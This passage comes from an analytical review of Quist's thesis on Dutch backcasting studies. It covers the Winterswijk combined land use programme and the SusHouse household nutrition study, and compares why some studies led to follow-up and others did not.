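The researchers also built two scenarios for 2020, and both did better on the environment, economic value and jobs than a continuation of existing trends. They concluded that combined land use, with new technology and closed material cycles, could reduce the environmental burden by up to a factor of ten, half the STD programme's goal. They worked backwards from the vision at several stages to find out which technologies, organisations and rules were missing, but as in the protein study, they had no formal method for this. The study produced nine project proposals and one proposal for a research programme.

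### The province takes over

De Kuijer managed the project himself, although most STD projects had a well-known outsider in this role. Quist describes him as its vision champion, someone who keeps promoting the desired future and finds money and allies for it. De Kuijer had put the topic on the programme's agenda and dealt with the ministry's objections. He then persuaded organisations in the region to pay and prepared them to continue without him.

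Organisations that contributed money could join a steering group, which started in November 1996 with twenty members. The group became formally responsible for the project in February 1997, although De Kuijer and his team still prepared its decisions. In July it decided to continue after the STD programme ended its part. The province agreed to coordinate the work if the others stayed involved, and formally took over on 1 December 1997. The provincial commissioner for agriculture and the environment, who chaired the new steering group, became the next vision champion.

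The July decision is weak evidence of the joint learning Quist counts it as, because members could also have voted to continue in the hope of subsidies or new business. Most members had dealt with De Kuijer individually and met each other only at steering group meetings. The group consisted of the heads of organisations. The farmers' unions supported combined land use from the start, but many of the farmers they represented did not, and the organisers involved individual farmers much later.

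### Eight projects and no programme budget

The follow-up programme was supposed to build on the momentum of 1997 but could not start until late 1999. The minister of Agriculture spoke in favour of it at a symposium in Winterswijk in late 1998, but the ministry gave it no budget of its own. The organisers had to apply for funding for each project separately, through the ministry's ordinary subsidy schemes or European ones. Applicants found it harder to show that a single project was innovative, presumably because much of the novelty lay in the combination.

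All eight projects eventually got money, though often less than planned. The province contributed about €5 million in staff time and funds. The accompanying research at Wageningen University & Research cost around €2.5 million. The Ministry of Agriculture paid two thirds of this and had to take the money from existing research budgets. As with Profetas, the research funding was mostly redirected public research money.

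The table sorts the projects by outcome, as Quist found them in 2005 and 2006. The budgets exclude most of the Wageningen research.

| Project | Budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pastures and arable fields | €130,000 | Carried out |
| Mixed plantations | about €230,000 | Carried out |
| Communication and exchange | not given | Carried out |
| Low-emission pig stable | about €200,000 | Weakened: a simpler version built elsewhere |
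| Compost and biogas from manure | about €250,000 | Weakened: process tested, no plant in the region |
| Grass refinery | about €175,000 | Dropped after a pilot |
| Water collection at the Stortelersbeek | €350,000 | Dropped in Winterswijk, pilot moved elsewhere |
| Farming, nature and recreation in the Winterswijkse Poort | not given | Dropped after the planning stage |

### What farmers carried out

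Fourteen farmers brought back traditional ways of managing some of their fields, so that a wider range of plants could grow among the fodder crops. This attracted more kinds of animals and made the fields more pleasant for visitors. Eight farmers and landowners planted trees for fruit, nuts and high-quality timber, grew mushrooms, and grazed cattle on the same land. People in the neighbouring province of Overijssel later copied these plantations.

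Both projects were small, and each farmer could try the new practice on a few fields while running the rest of the farm as before. Neither project addressed the economics. The plantation project, which focused on research, did not study how to sell the nuts, mushrooms and fruit, and the project on mixed fields did not arrange payment for farmers who looked after the landscape. Farmers became more enthusiastic as the work went on, and others wanted to join, but this does not show that mixed fields could support themselves without subsidies.

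The communication project produced a manual for the backcasting method, a computer model of land use in the region, and a network in which farmers and officials from Winterswijk and other areas compared experiences. *Meervoudig Duurzaam Landgebruik Winterswijk, kennisoverdracht en publiciteit* (Korevaar and van Loenen, 2003) gives a 32-page overview of the programme's publications, newsletters and articles from 1998 to 2002. It shows how much publicity there was, but not whether anyone acted on it.

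### Why the other projects failed

Nuon, Wageningen researchers and several companies designed a pig stable that would reduce emissions by 90% and reuse the animals' heat. A local farmer was willing to build one, but the Ministry of Agriculture at first refused to contribute. Then swine fever broke out, pig farmers got into financial trouble, and Nuon worried that being associated with pigs would hurt its image. The farmer decided against the stable, which would have added €3 to €4 to the cost of each pig. Nutreco, an animal feed company, built a cheaper and less ambitious one at its own site in Boxmeer. It had finished testing by the end of 2006 and planned to start selling the successful parts in 2007. Quist counts this as a spin-off. Some of the technology may have reached other farms, but the energy-producing stable designed for Winterswijk was never built.

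Another pig farmer, Jan Leemkuil, worked with the German composting firm AGR on a process that turned manure and plant waste into biogas and compost. They tested it, but the programme never demonstrated it at full scale. AGR already had similar plants in Germany and was more interested in cross-border cooperation than in this installation. Existing rules also banned processing such waste at places that handled food crops. Leemkuil still planned to invest €1 to €1.5 million in a larger installation if he could get the permits. It would pay for itself only if the compost sold for €22 a tonne.

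The grass refinery was meant to make fodder from grass grown in nature areas. The partners built a small pilot plant in Groningen province at the site of Avebe, the starch producer that had also helped pay for the protein study. Avebe then returned to its core business and left the project. The fodder cooperative ABCTA lost interest because grass from nature areas contained too little protein to be worth processing. The remaining partners tried to make a substitute for the peat in potting soil, but peat was cheaper. Their €20 million business plan needed free grass from 10,000 to 15,000 hectares.

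At the Stortelersbeek, a stream near Winterswijk, farmers were to collect and filter rainwater and sell it to the water company while continuing to grow crops. The researchers produced a detailed plan and new knowledge of the local hydrology. But nobody had settled how much the company would pay or who legally owned the water, and a farmer whose land was essential to the scheme hesitated. The regional water company had meanwhile merged with others to form Vitens, which no longer urgently needed new sources in Winterswijk.

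In the Winterswijkse Poort area, residents and farmers drew up a joint design, and several farmers had plans made to add new activities to their farms. None of the plans went ahead. Quist's only explanation is that farmers were reluctant to change how they farmed. He treats this reluctance as institutional resistance because the new practices were not yet acceptable among farmers and lacked supporting rules.

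The lack of a paying customer hindered most of these cases. The stable, the compost and the grass products cost too much at market prices, and the water scheme had no agreed price. The researchers had designed combinations that would benefit a whole region, but each depended on one company or farmer who expected to profit from it. Swine fever and company mergers made this worse, and the two-year delay left more time for such disruptions.

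### How the study entered local plans

Swine fever hurt the pig projects but helped to bring combined land use into official plans. After outbreaks in the 1990s, the Dutch government introduced a Reconstruction Act for areas with intensive livestock farming. The act was originally meant to concentrate this farming in fewer places to make disease easier to control. By the time provinces and municipalities drew up their plans, the policy had expanded to include nature, water, landscape and the rural economy.

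The municipality of Winterswijk prepared a reconstruction plan for its eastern part together with WCL Winterswijk and regional authorities. For the plan, De Kuijer and another of the study's main researchers, who had by then started a consultancy together called KDO, repeated the study's method for the whole WCL area and later for the eastern part alone. Quist reports that the resulting rules encourage combined land use, whereas reconstruction plans usually just made farming less intensive. This is his strongest example of institutionalisation in the region, since a plan can outlast the people and budgets behind a project.

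Quist cites interviews with De Kuijer and one other person for this claim. The link is easy to trace because De Kuijer had managed the study and his firm was involved in the planning, but he also had an interest in the study appearing influential.

Official documents show that much other policy work was under way at the time. The provincial executive's draft *Reconstructieplan Achterhoek en Liemers* of 2004 covers the wider region for the years up to 2015. According to its summary, the 1997 swine fever epidemic was the direct reason for the law behind the plan. The plan's tasks include developing combinations of functions and payments for "green and blue services", meaning the care of landscape and water, which are close to the study's ideas. But according to the summary, reconstruction brings hardly any new policy and is mainly meant to carry out existing policy faster. The exceptions are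 the zoning of intensive livestock farming, water storage and a pig-free strip along the river IJssel.

The plan is poor evidence that the study influenced the wider region, because officials had several other reasons to combine functions. The evidence for eastern Winterswijk is better. Provincie Gelderland's *Uitwerkingsplan reconstructie Winterswijk Oost* (2005) records that the local land development committee drew up a detailed plan for that area at the province's request. The provincial parliament adopted the regional plan in February 2005, and the executive asked it to adopt the detailed plan in October.

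Quist found that existing development plans generally kept land uses apart and ruled out some combinations, although planners were starting to include the study's principles in new ones. The municipality later prepared a new zoning plan for all its rural land. SAB Arnhem's *Bestemmingsplan Integrale herziening buitengebied Winterswijk* says this was because the plans then in force, from 1987 and 1989, no longer matched practice or newer policy, including the reconstruction plan. Farms were closing, and other businesses were moving in. The zoning therefore had to change with or without the study.

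### Changed practice and repetition elsewhere

Quist also found changes at organisations that had taken part. The province applied what it had learned to other rural areas, such as a veal-producing area in the north of the Veluwe. It had previously concentrated on nature targets, but now paid more attention to whole farming systems. The regional water board, Rijn en IJssel, began to consider combined land use in its other projects, and Vitens applied the principles when it developed new areas for water production. Quist's evidence for all three comes largely from one joint interview, so the general direction of change is more certain than its extent at any of the organisations.

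After the Stortelersbeek scheme failed, the water board moved the pilot to the Lankheet estate near Haaksbergen, in Overijssel, where reed beds remove nutrients from the water before it flows into a neighbouring nature area. The project had a budget of €4 million, more than ten times that of the failed scheme, and the European Union provided half. It also had a simpler aim, since it no longer depended on a water company buying drinking water from farmers.

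Researchers in Wageningen became more used to working across disciplines and involving outsiders, although most of their work was still on single-purpose farming. The national agricultural research council commissioned about €200,000 worth of studies on technologies that the feasibility study had identified as critical, including sensors and manure processing. The council stopped commissioning these studies when it became a different organisation in late 1999.

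KDO took the method to other regions, often with money from Habiforum, a national programme for the innovative use of space. It helped develop a vision for the land along the IJssel near Zwolle, and then a more detailed plan for a smaller area between the city and the river. The smaller project included a fund to pay for landscape and water services; Winterswijk still had no such fund. KDO also worked in Wierden, near Almelo, and in the Noordwaard, farmland that the government wanted to open to occasional flooding.

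The Noordwaard project had a budget of about €300 million and would change land use on a far larger scale than the Winterswijk project. But the money was for protection against river floods, a legal duty with strong political support, and the government would have needed more room for rivers even without a backcasting study. Part of the method and some of the principles came from Winterswijk. Quist therefore classes the work in other regions as spin-off, and notes that other developments strongly influenced it.

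Quist is equally cautious about the programme's effect on national policy. Researchers who knew and liked the Winterswijk work moved into senior positions at the Ministry of Agriculture, and he thinks the programme contributed to the ministry's acceptance of combined land use. But he attributes the ministry's growing interest to a much larger debate about the future of Dutch farming. People in national networks on rural land told him they saw the programme as regional, driven by researchers and imposed on Winterswijk from above. He also found that Wageningen used backcasting to plan research on livestock and crops, but he found no evidence that the method had come from Winterswijk. He describes the overall result after nine years as a niche, or a set of related niches.

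### What survived after 2006

In late 2006, funders approved a follow-up that brought the mixed fields and plantations together. The participants had hoped to double the area of mixed fields to more than 250 hectares, but it stayed the same. Quist's record of the projects ends in early 2007, when some of the farmers and estate owners began working on a fund to pay for landscape and water services.

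Public works in eastern Winterswijk continued for at least another decade. Waterschap Rijn en IJssel's *Ontwerp projectplan Waterwet 'Herinrichting Osink-Bemersbeek te Winterswijk Oost'* (2017) sets out the water board's plans to give two streams a more natural form and improve water management for new nature. Gemeente Winterswijk's *Vastgesteld wijzigingsplan Natuurpercelen Oost fase II* (2018) records that, a year later, the municipality changed the zoning of several plots in the redevelopment area from "agricultural – cultural landscape" to "nature". This may be good for wildlife, but it formally separates nature from farming, which is the older approach the study had tried to replace. It would be wrong to count such projects as successes of the study just because they are in the same place.

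The WCL platform has also survived, although it existed before the researchers arrived. Twenty-seven years after the steering group decided to continue, the consultants van Leeuwen and Faber (2024) wrote a study for the platform, *Haalbaarheidsstudie Kleinschaligheidstoeslag in Winterswijk*, on whether a supplement to pay for small-scale landscape would be feasible.

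## Household nutrition: a study that left little beyond reports

The household study, the last of the three that Quist followed up, led to no research programme, product or local plan. Quist had organised the study himself, so he had little reason to invent such a poor result, but his explanations for it may not be impartial.

### A research project about households

SusHouse used a method that Vergragt and others first tried in an STD study on washing clothes. The researchers kept the STD programme's twentyfold goal but started from what people do at home instead of from technologies and supply chains. They gave more weight to cultural change and aimed more at designers than at policymakers. Six research groups in five countries ran nine backcasting studies, three each on nutrition, clothing care and shelter. The nutrition studies took place in the Netherlands, Britain and Hungary.

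The European Union gave SusHouse about €2 million, or about €220,000 for each of the nine studies if divided equally. For the Dutch nutrition study, Quist mentions EU funding of about €100,000 in one chapter and a budget of about €200,000 in another, without explaining the difference. Even €200,000 is only a tenth of what he gives for the protein study or the Winterswijk study.

Between 40 and 50 people from 20 to 30 organisations took part, most of them only briefly. The researchers held 31 interviews in 1998 and two one-day workshops, and sent out a questionnaire between the workshops. At the first workshop, in November 1998, a professional facilitator asked how people could eat sustainably in 2050. The participants included people from Unilever, Philips, Boekos, the kitchen manufacturer Atag, an association of rural women and the Ministry of the Environment. They brainstormed and sorted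 their ideas into five rough scenarios.

In 1999 the researchers turned this material into three visions and assessed them. They presented the results in January 2000 at a second workshop with 22 people, about 60% of whom had attended the first. The participants discussed the visions in the morning. In the afternoon they split into three groups, and each group worked backwards from one vision and drafted proposals for follow-up.

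### Three ways of eating in 2050

In the vision called Intelligent Cooking and Storing, people have little time and leave much of the work to technology. The kitchen keeps track of the food and orders more, and an "intelligent front door" accepts deliveries when nobody is home. Ready meals come in biodegradable packaging with a microchip that gives the microwave cooking instructions. The household reuses heat and water and gets some of its protein from the kind of food the protein study proposed.

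Super-Rant combines the supermarket and the restaurant in a neighbourhood food centre. People go there to shop, collect a take-away meal or eat together, and can take out a subscription with the neighbourhood cook. Many homes have only a microwave, a kettle and a small fridge. The centre's waste provides energy for the area.

In Local and Green, people grow much of their own food and make compost at home. They buy the rest fresh and in season from local growers and small shops. Imported food is still available but expensive, because the price includes the environmental costs.

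For each vision, the researchers asked which changes in technology, culture and organisation it would require. Intelligent Cooking and Storing needed much more efficient appliances, consumers who accepted substitutes for meat, and supermarkets that had become delivery and food management services. Quist calls this analysis preliminary, and his summary lists the changes without dates or order.

None of the visions did well in every assessment. Intelligent Cooking and Storing and Local and Green could both greatly reduce the environmental burden, but Local and Green would require the largest economic changes. Super-Rant would increase energy use if its kitchens performed like existing restaurants. The researchers held three small focus groups, with environmentally committed householders in Rotterdam, doctoral researchers in industrial design in Delft, and rural women in North Holland. These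 groups liked Local and Green best and criticised Super-Rant most. A large majority preferred the way they already lived to all three visions.

### Good workshops

The study was a success by the usual standards for a workshop. Companies, government, research organisations and public interest groups all took part, although public interest groups sent only three people to the first workshop and two to the second. Participants had a lot of influence on the content, since the visions came from their ideas and they drafted the follow-up proposals, but they had little say over the procedure. On average, they rated both workshops positively.

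Some of them also came to see the problem differently. The study found that eating out has a considerably higher environmental impact than eating at home, which made restaurants and caterers a more important subject. It also cast doubt on the popular view that replacing products with services is good for the environment. At the second workshop, participants argued that the high-tech vision mostly continued existing trends, while the other two contained social values that the government might want to support.

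Quist counts these changes as higher-order learning, but his evidence is thin. For the point about eating out, he relies on the study's own report and an interview with Silvester, who later wrote a follow-up proposal with him. He found no joint learning. Each of the three visions had supporters, and some participants were interested in the general topic but favoured none of them. Te Riele, another interviewee, told him that interesting workshops and enthusiastic participants are not enough to produce follow-up.

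### Three proposals and no money

Some participants tried to continue. At the first workshop, Boekos's research manager met the manager of TNO Kathalys, an institute for sustainable product development run by TNO and Delft University of Technology. Their contact led to a workshop in late 1999 on household appliances for preparing Novel Protein Foods, which several kitchen equipment producers attended. TNO Kathalys, Philips and Boekos then developed a proposal for EET, a government programme that funded radical environmental innovations, but EET rejected it.

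In 2000 the Boekos manager used the SusHouse workshops to build a larger alliance with TNO Kathalys, Delft, Wageningen and the environmental organisation De Kleine Aarde. The partners wanted to coordinate the development of sustainable food and sustainable kitchens, and applied for €450,000 in a contest held by NIDO, the Dutch National Initiative for Sustainable Development. Another proposal won, and NIDO funded only the winner.

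Quist and Silvester entered the same contest in 2001 with a plan, also for €450,000, to make restaurants and catering more sustainable. Their partners were TNO Kathalys, the Agricultural Economics Institute and the industry board for hotels and catering, in which employers and unions worked together. NIDO nominated the plan and paid for a more detailed version, but then rejected it.

The plan for restaurants and catering came from the Super-Rant vision but left out most of the community life. Super-Rant had the worst results in the environmental assessment and the focus groups, yet it led to the proposal that got furthest. Researchers saw the high impact of eating out as a good reason to study it. None of the organisations took up Local and Green, which the focus groups had liked best.

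It is unclear why the proposals failed. Quist reports no explanation from EET or NIDO, and he did not examine the quality of the proposals. Luiten, one of his interviewees, suggested that they were too fragmented and lacked coherence. Competition also played a part, since even a good proposal can lose when only one can win. Quist found no evidence that resistance from established interests was the main reason.

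The organisations behind the proposals could not or would not pay for the work themselves. They had been interested enough to spend staff time writing the proposals, but Quist concludes that they did not make the subject a priority. Two companies that might have continued also dropped out. Atag was leading a project on environmentally friendly kitchen equipment when it suffered heavy losses in 1999. Its competitor Etna took it over, and Atag soon stopped taking part in both that project and the household study. Boekos withdrew after it was taken over in 2001.

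These alliances existed only to develop proposals and obtain money for them, so they broke up when the funders refused, and the visions faded too. The work on eating out continued only as a graduate student's project with Deli xL, a restaurant supplier. Delft's online repository lists the study's final report, Quist's *Towards sustainable Shopping, Cooking and Eating in the Netherlands* (2000), but has no file of it.

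### What SusHouse had promised

Judging the study by its follow-up may be too strict, because SusHouse was a research project. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists its intended results as a set of scenarios "endorsed by a range of social partners", a comparison between countries, and a tested method that companies, governments and public interest groups could use themselves. The list does not include getting anyone to act on the scenarios. Vergragt, one of the project's leading researchers, told Quist that the EU did not accept follow-up as a core objective of a research project and did not pay for it. This explains the lack of follow-up better than the reason Quist gives elsewhere in his thesis, which is that follow-up is difficult.

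The organisers discussed follow-up among themselves and designed the second round of workshops partly to produce it. The study's CORDIS entry also includes a promise of "clear policy relevance" for local, national and European governments. While the household study was under way, the Dutch Ministry of the Environment commissioned its own study of food consumption. Some of the ministry study's recommendations were similar, especially on eating out, but a ministry official said that the ministry had used the household study only as a source of inspiration, not in its policy analysis or agenda.

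The method stayed in use longer than the visions did. In *The SusHouse Methodology*, Vergragt and Green (2001) recommend it to designers who lead innovation projects with many different participants. Researchers later used it to study paint supply chains in the Netherlands and Portugal and to help set up an ecodesign network in a developing country. Delft taught the method to its students, and the Open University in Britain used some of the scenarios in a course.

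Nearly all of these users were academics. The companies, governments and public interest groups that were supposed to carry out their own analyses hardly appear among them, apart from Deli xL, which took part in the student project. Milieu Centraal used the study's environmental data but not its method. The project therefore only partly achieved even its official aims.

### Ideas that turned up elsewhere

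Several later projects and products resembled the visions. HiCS, an international project on customised services, worked on food delivery in several countries and involved people and organisations from SusHouse. Some of these people and organisations also took part in Suspronet, a European network on combining products with services, which had a section on food. Siemens began selling an intelligent front door.

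The people Quist asked said that none of this came from the household study. Luiten did not consider HiCS a spin-off, and Tukker, who co-edited a book on Suspronet's work, denied that the study had influenced the network's work on food. Siemens's door had no connection with sustainability. Quist suggests that the same people may have brought similar ideas to SusHouse and HiCS, which would make HiCS look like a result of the study even though it was not. Participants may still have picked up something in the workshops and used it later without remembering the source, but interviews can't show this.

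Dutch environmental policy also moved closer to the long-term thinking behind SusHouse, but paid less attention to the study's subject, household consumption. Vergragt's *Back-Casting for Environmental Sustainability* begins with the national environmental policy plan of 2001, which said that persistent problems required "system innovations", sometimes over more than a generation. The plan introduced "transition management" for energy and transport, biodiversity and natural resources, and agriculture, but not for household consumption. Around the same time, the Ministry of the Environment cut the number of staff working on sustainable consumption.

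### Would more time or another country have made a difference?

Large changes in diet would take much longer than the roughly five years between the study and Quist's interviews, but the first signs of follow-up should have been visible by then. Profetas, for example, started three and a half years after the protein study. In the household study, the participants had written all their proposals by 2001, and the alliances behind them had broken up, so nothing remained that could have grown with a few more years. Somebody may have returned to the ideas after 2005, and Quist's interviews could have missed small effects.

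The British and Hungarian nutrition studies used the same method and had similar results. The Manchester research group that ran the British study later investigated the future of particular foods, such as peas, yoghurt and chicken, with money from a research council. It also tried, without success, to interest companies from the workshops in a lighter version of the method aimed at developing new business.

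The Hungarian researchers, based at a food industry college in Szeged, wrote several proposals and used scenarios and workshops in projects on Hungary's regions and its future in the EU. One of them, Tóth, told Quist that nobody in Hungary had studied food so comprehensively before and that the participants had valued being involved.

In both countries, the known follow-up came from the researchers who had organised the study. The evidence is weaker than for the Netherlands because it comes mainly from these organisers, and nobody systematically checked what the other participants did afterwards. Quist's comparison also leaves out the six SusHouse studies on clothing care and shelter.

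## What separated the studies that had effects from the one that did not

The protein study and the Winterswijk study led to research programmes, pilots and new local plans, while the household study led to three rejected funding proposals. To find out why, Quist compared the studies on everything he had recorded about them, from their budgets to what the participants had learned. He found eleven differences between the household study and the other two. Three cases are too few to show which of these mattered, but the comparison is evidence against some common ideas about what makes such a study effective.

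All three studies succeeded as research projects. Each brought together companies, officials, researchers and public interest groups, produced at least one vision, changed how some participants saw the problem, and ended with proposals for follow-up. These results gave little reason to expect that one of the studies would have almost no effect afterwards. The studies differed more in their funding, backing and participants' commitment.

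| | Protein study | Winterswijk study | Household study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | about €2 million | about €2 million | about €200,000 |
| People taking part | 100–150 | 100–150 | 40–50 |
| Organisations | 50–60 | 50–60 | 20–30 |
| Visions | one, refined over time | one, refined over time | three |
| Participants' contribution | attendance, co-funding and research time | attendance, co-funding and research time | attendance at workshops |
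| Influence on content | high for a small group | high for several small groups | high for everyone |
| Institutional protection | yes | yes | none |
| Vision champions | two | two | none |
| Main aim | follow-up | follow-up | academic results and a tested method |
| Joint learning | yes | yes | none found |
| Follow-up | substantial | substantial | very little |

The protein and Winterswijk columns are almost identical. Both studies belonged to the STD programme, so they had the same sponsors, central office and long-term goal. Two successes in unrelated programmes would have been stronger evidence.

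The two studies differed more in their follow-up. Companies did more after the protein study, including product development and marketing, whereas they did little beyond research after the Winterswijk study. The Winterswijk programme had 50 to 100 participants and Profetas had 20 to 50, partly because combined land use required individual farmers to take part. The Winterswijk programme also led to further projects, while Profetas had led to none by late 2006.

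### How much money followed

Quist estimated how much money each group of later activities attracted. He did not total the figures, but they give a rough idea of scale.

After the protein study, Profetas received about €1.5 million, and companies spent €5 to €10 million on product development and supply chains. The environment ministry's activities cost up to €500,000, as did those of public interest groups. The total is €6.5 to €12.5 million, excluding investments by small producers, for which the source gives no figure.

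Work that followed the Winterswijk study received €8 to €17.5 million in total: €5 to €10 million for the regional programme, €2 to €5 million for projects that grew out of it, €1 to €2 million for work on visions for other regions, and up to €500,000 for studies for national research bodies. The regional programme's figure includes the €2.5 million for research at Wageningen that Quist lists separately. For the household study, he found less than €200,000, most of it staff time spent on proposals.

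The two successful studies cost about €2 million each, and every euro was followed by three to nine euros of later spending. How much of that spending the studies caused is unknown, because nobody knows what the funders and companies would have spent without them. Much of the research money, both for Profetas and at Wageningen, would probably have gone to other research if the studies had never taken place.

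The totals also depend on what counts as connected to the study. Quist names Campina among the companies behind the largest sum in the protein case, although he could not confirm that the study had influenced Campina's Valess. Advertising for Valess alone cost €3 million. He also lists Campina's entry into the market among the outside factors that helped the follow-up, so the launch appears both as a result of the study and as an outside cause of its results.

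He was stricter about what to count in the Winterswijk case. He left out Nutreco's pig stable, which probably cost several million euros including the related business development, because the programme had hardly influenced it. He also left out the €300 million for the Noordwaard, which would have made the Winterswijk total at least 18 times larger. Both decisions seem right, but a total that depends this much on what is counted is a poor measure of a study's influence.

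### Fourteen propositions

Before comparing the cases, Quist drew 14 propositions from theories of participation, learning and technological change. Twelve are about what increases follow-up, and two are about what increases higher-order learning. He called them propositions because he thought his framework was not yet mature enough for hypotheses. He judged nine confirmed and one rejected, and left four undecided.

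| Proposition | What the cases showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **More follow-up results if:** | | |
| participants have much influence on the content | high for everyone only in the household study | undecided |
| participants have much influence on the process | low in all three | rejected |
| participants contribute more than attendance | only in the two successful studies | confirmed |
| there is more higher-order learning | present in all three, but less in the household study | undecided |
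| there is more joint learning | only in the two successful studies | confirmed |
| the vision gives people a clear direction and tasks | weaker in the household study | confirmed |
| the study has a single vision | three visions in the household study | confirmed |
| the vision stays stable | found in both successful studies | confirmed |
| the vision is flexible | found in both successful studies | confirmed |
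| the study has institutional protection | only in the two successful studies | confirmed |
| a vision champion emerges | only in the two successful studies | confirmed |
| the study matches the five-step framework | good match in all three | undecided |
| **More higher-order learning results if:** | | |
| participants come from more varied backgrounds | varied in all three | undecided |
| participants are more closely involved | less involved in the household study | confirmed |

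"Confirmed" means only that the proposition fits these three cases. Seven of the nine confirmations rest on the same contrast between the household study and the other two studies. The remaining two confirmations, on stability and flexibility, have no contrast because the household study's visions faded too soon for Quist to use them.

Quist was also inconsistent about propositions concerning factors that did not vary across the three cases. Participants came from varied backgrounds in all three studies, and he left the proposition about variety undecided because he had no case with less of it. He should have left the proposition about participants' control over the process undecided for the same reason. The organisers controlled the process in every study, and two of the studies still had plenty of follow-up. This shows that a study can have follow-up without giving participants control.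 It doesn't show that more control would make no difference, because none of the studies tried it.

Quist had thought the cases unlikely to support both stability and flexibility, but he accepted both because people had kept the core of each vision and adapted the rest. In the protein case, the core was that attractive, environmentally sound foods made from non-animal protein should be important in future diets. Researchers, companies and officials each changed the details to suit their own work. In the Winterswijk case, the vision hardly changed within the region, but people elsewhere used its principles to write new ones.

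This is plausible, since an organisation is more likely to adopt an idea it can adapt. But it is hard to disprove, because one can decide in hindsight that whichever parts of a vision survived were its core. Quist acknowledges that he did not systematically study which parts of a vision must stay the same. Valess departs from the core itself because it uses milk protein.

### Influence, learning and method

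Very little followed from the household study, even though all the participants helped to shape its content and theories of participation generally predict that people who help shape a plan will be more committed to it. In the protein study, a few technologists and research directors had largely settled the direction before the main project began. In the Winterswijk study, small groups had a strong say at a few points, and most other participants had to work with what these groups had decided.

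Quist concluded that it can be enough to give a few key participants a lot of influence and use a wider group to test and spread their ideas. But participation is supposed to give people a say in matters that affect them, and he saw that listening mainly to those with money and authority may increase follow-up while making the process less democratic. He suggested that broad participation may suit studies that seek public acceptance, while a narrower group may suit those that seek follow-up. Loeber's criticism of the protein study's workshops illustrates the drawbacks of the narrower approach.

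People in all three studies changed how they saw the problem. This happened more in the two successful studies, but Quist did not think the difference convincing enough to confirm the proposition. He mentions that Van de Kerkhof also found considerable individual learning in a Dutch project on long-term climate options, which had limited follow-up. These findings matter for anyone who judges a workshop by what participants say they learned, because a participant may return to work with new ideas but without a budget or any colleagues who share them. Quist called the process that connects a study to its follow-up the "linking pin", and wrote that his framework did not yet explain it.

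Quist found more higher-order learning than many other researchers had. He considered two possible explanations, that backcasting is good at producing such learning and that the definition he took from Brown and colleagues is too easy to meet.

The evidence for the confirmed proposition on joint learning is partly circular. In the Winterswijk case, one sign of joint learning was the steering group's decision to continue. That decision also started the follow-up programme, so it is not good evidence of what caused the programme.

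All three studies matched the five-step framework, combined several disciplines and used the same four types of methods, from design to project management. Applying the method well was therefore not enough to produce follow-up. Quist thought it might still be necessary but could not test this, because his selection criteria excluded unfinished studies and those with few kinds of participants.

Quist compared backcasting with other approaches mainly on their aims and methods. He thought it was too early to compare its results with those of the Dutch policy of transition management. He also thought that looking backwards didn't fully distinguish backcasting from other methods based on desirable futures. If he is right, the results of the protein and Winterswijk studies may be better evidence about well-funded programmes with a clear goal than about backcasting.

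### Eleven differences and one failure

The main weakness of the comparison is that the protein and Winterswijk studies had all eleven factors that might help, and the household study had none of them. Any of the 2,047 possible combinations of one or more factors would therefore explain the three outcomes equally well. Quist wrote that his results "do not allow for ranking the enabling factors" and that all of them might even be required.

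The tenfold difference in budget could explain several of the other differences. With €2 million, organisers can pay researchers for months of work, hire a well-connected project manager and stay in touch with companies between meetings. The budget difference also weakens the finding that a single vision works better than several. The household study had about €67,000 for each of its three visions, while the protein study spent about €2 million on one. Quist's explanation is that a group with only one vision to consider is more likely to adopt it as its own. That could be true, but a vision with thirty times the funding would probably have done better anyway.

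Quist treated a sufficient budget as a necessary condition and left it out of his table of factors, but listed it among the important factors in his written conclusions. Neither account shows whether a vision champion or ministry backing would make up for a budget of only €200,000.

Some of the eleven differences also overlap. Quist thought that the household study's visions had greatly stimulated the participants' thinking during the workshops, but he rated this effect as moderate to low because the participants had been so little involved. Low involvement therefore counts twice, as its own difference and as part of the rating of the visions. That rating also depends on how far people and resources mobilised behind a vision, which is nearly the same thing as follow-up.

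The same goes for vision champions, since finding money and allies is part of the definition. Quist and Silvester tried to do this with their plan for restaurants and catering, which NIDO nominated and then turned down. If NIDO had funded it, the household study would have led to a €450,000 programme, and a later researcher might have called one of them a vision champion. The study would still have had the same small budget, three visions and academic aims. A single funding decision could therefore have disrupted much of the pattern that supports the confirmed propositions.

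Quist deliberately took the household study from a different project to see how different settings related to follow-up, so it differed from the studies that had effects in nearly every way. He could have chosen a more informative failure from the STD programme. In his provisional overview, the programme's study of sustainable offices has a minus, and its study of closed greenhouses has a minus with a question mark. The idea of closed greenhouses came out of the same work on food as combined land use, in the same programme and with the same ministries behind it. Comparing the closed greenhouses study with the combined land use study would have ruled out many of the other explanations.

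A few studies in the overview don't fit the pattern neatly. The Dutch SusHouse study of clothing care belonged to the same academic project as the household study and used much the same method, but it was graded with a plus. If that grade is right, this kind of project can still lead to some follow-up. Two programmes at DLO, a large agricultural research organisation, have between two and three pluses. DLO controlled much of the money for later projects, so its staff depended less on outside funders than the people who wrote the household proposals did. This suggests that control over the next budget matters a great deal, but Quist had not investigated any of these studies as closely as his three main cases.

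### Memories, sponsors and the researcher's own work

In each case, Quist could not reliably tell what would have happened without the study. Flevoland, which the organisers had considered for the land-use study but not chosen, could have served as a comparison, though an imperfect one because its farms and landscape were very different from Winterswijk's. If combined land use had also entered local plans in Flevoland, the Winterswijk study would deserve less credit.

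The interviews could not fill this gap. Quist's checklist covered which activities had followed from the study or been considerably influenced by it, who had taken part and where the money had come from. It also covered outside events, but its questions on follow-up did not include what the organisation would have done without the study. Any answers would have been guesses, though a research manager might have remembered a rival proposal that lost out.

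Interviewees were recalling events from five to ten years earlier, and several had a stake in the answer. Linsen and Jansen, for example, had both sat on the Profetas committee, and De Kuijer and De Graaf worked for the consultancy that was applying the Winterswijk method in other regions. Such people know best how one project led to another, but they may also notice links to their own work more readily than other causes.

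Quist had worked on the protein and household studies, and had written a case study of Winterswijk with Vergragt in 2001. Vergragt had helped shape both the STD programme and SusHouse, and was also one of Quist's interviewees and one of his two thesis supervisors. Quist discloses his earlier work, and his access to people and internal documents probably improved the research. But many of his ratings, such as "high" or "moderate", depend on judgement, and nobody without ties to the programmes has checked his judgements against the same material.

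Some of the follow-up money came from organisations that had backed the studies. The Ministry of Agriculture, one of the STD programme's sponsors, paid for most of the Wageningen research on Winterswijk, and the province of Gelderland helped to pay for both the study and the regional programme. Institutional protection and follow-up therefore partly consisted of support from the same organisations at different times. These organisations might have continued to pay because they already favoured the idea, not because the study had persuaded them.

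This is less of a problem for Profetas. The Ministry of Agriculture provided only 13% of its budget, and the research councils provided most of the rest. The ministry had also resisted both studies at first, so its support was never certain.

### The case for tracing

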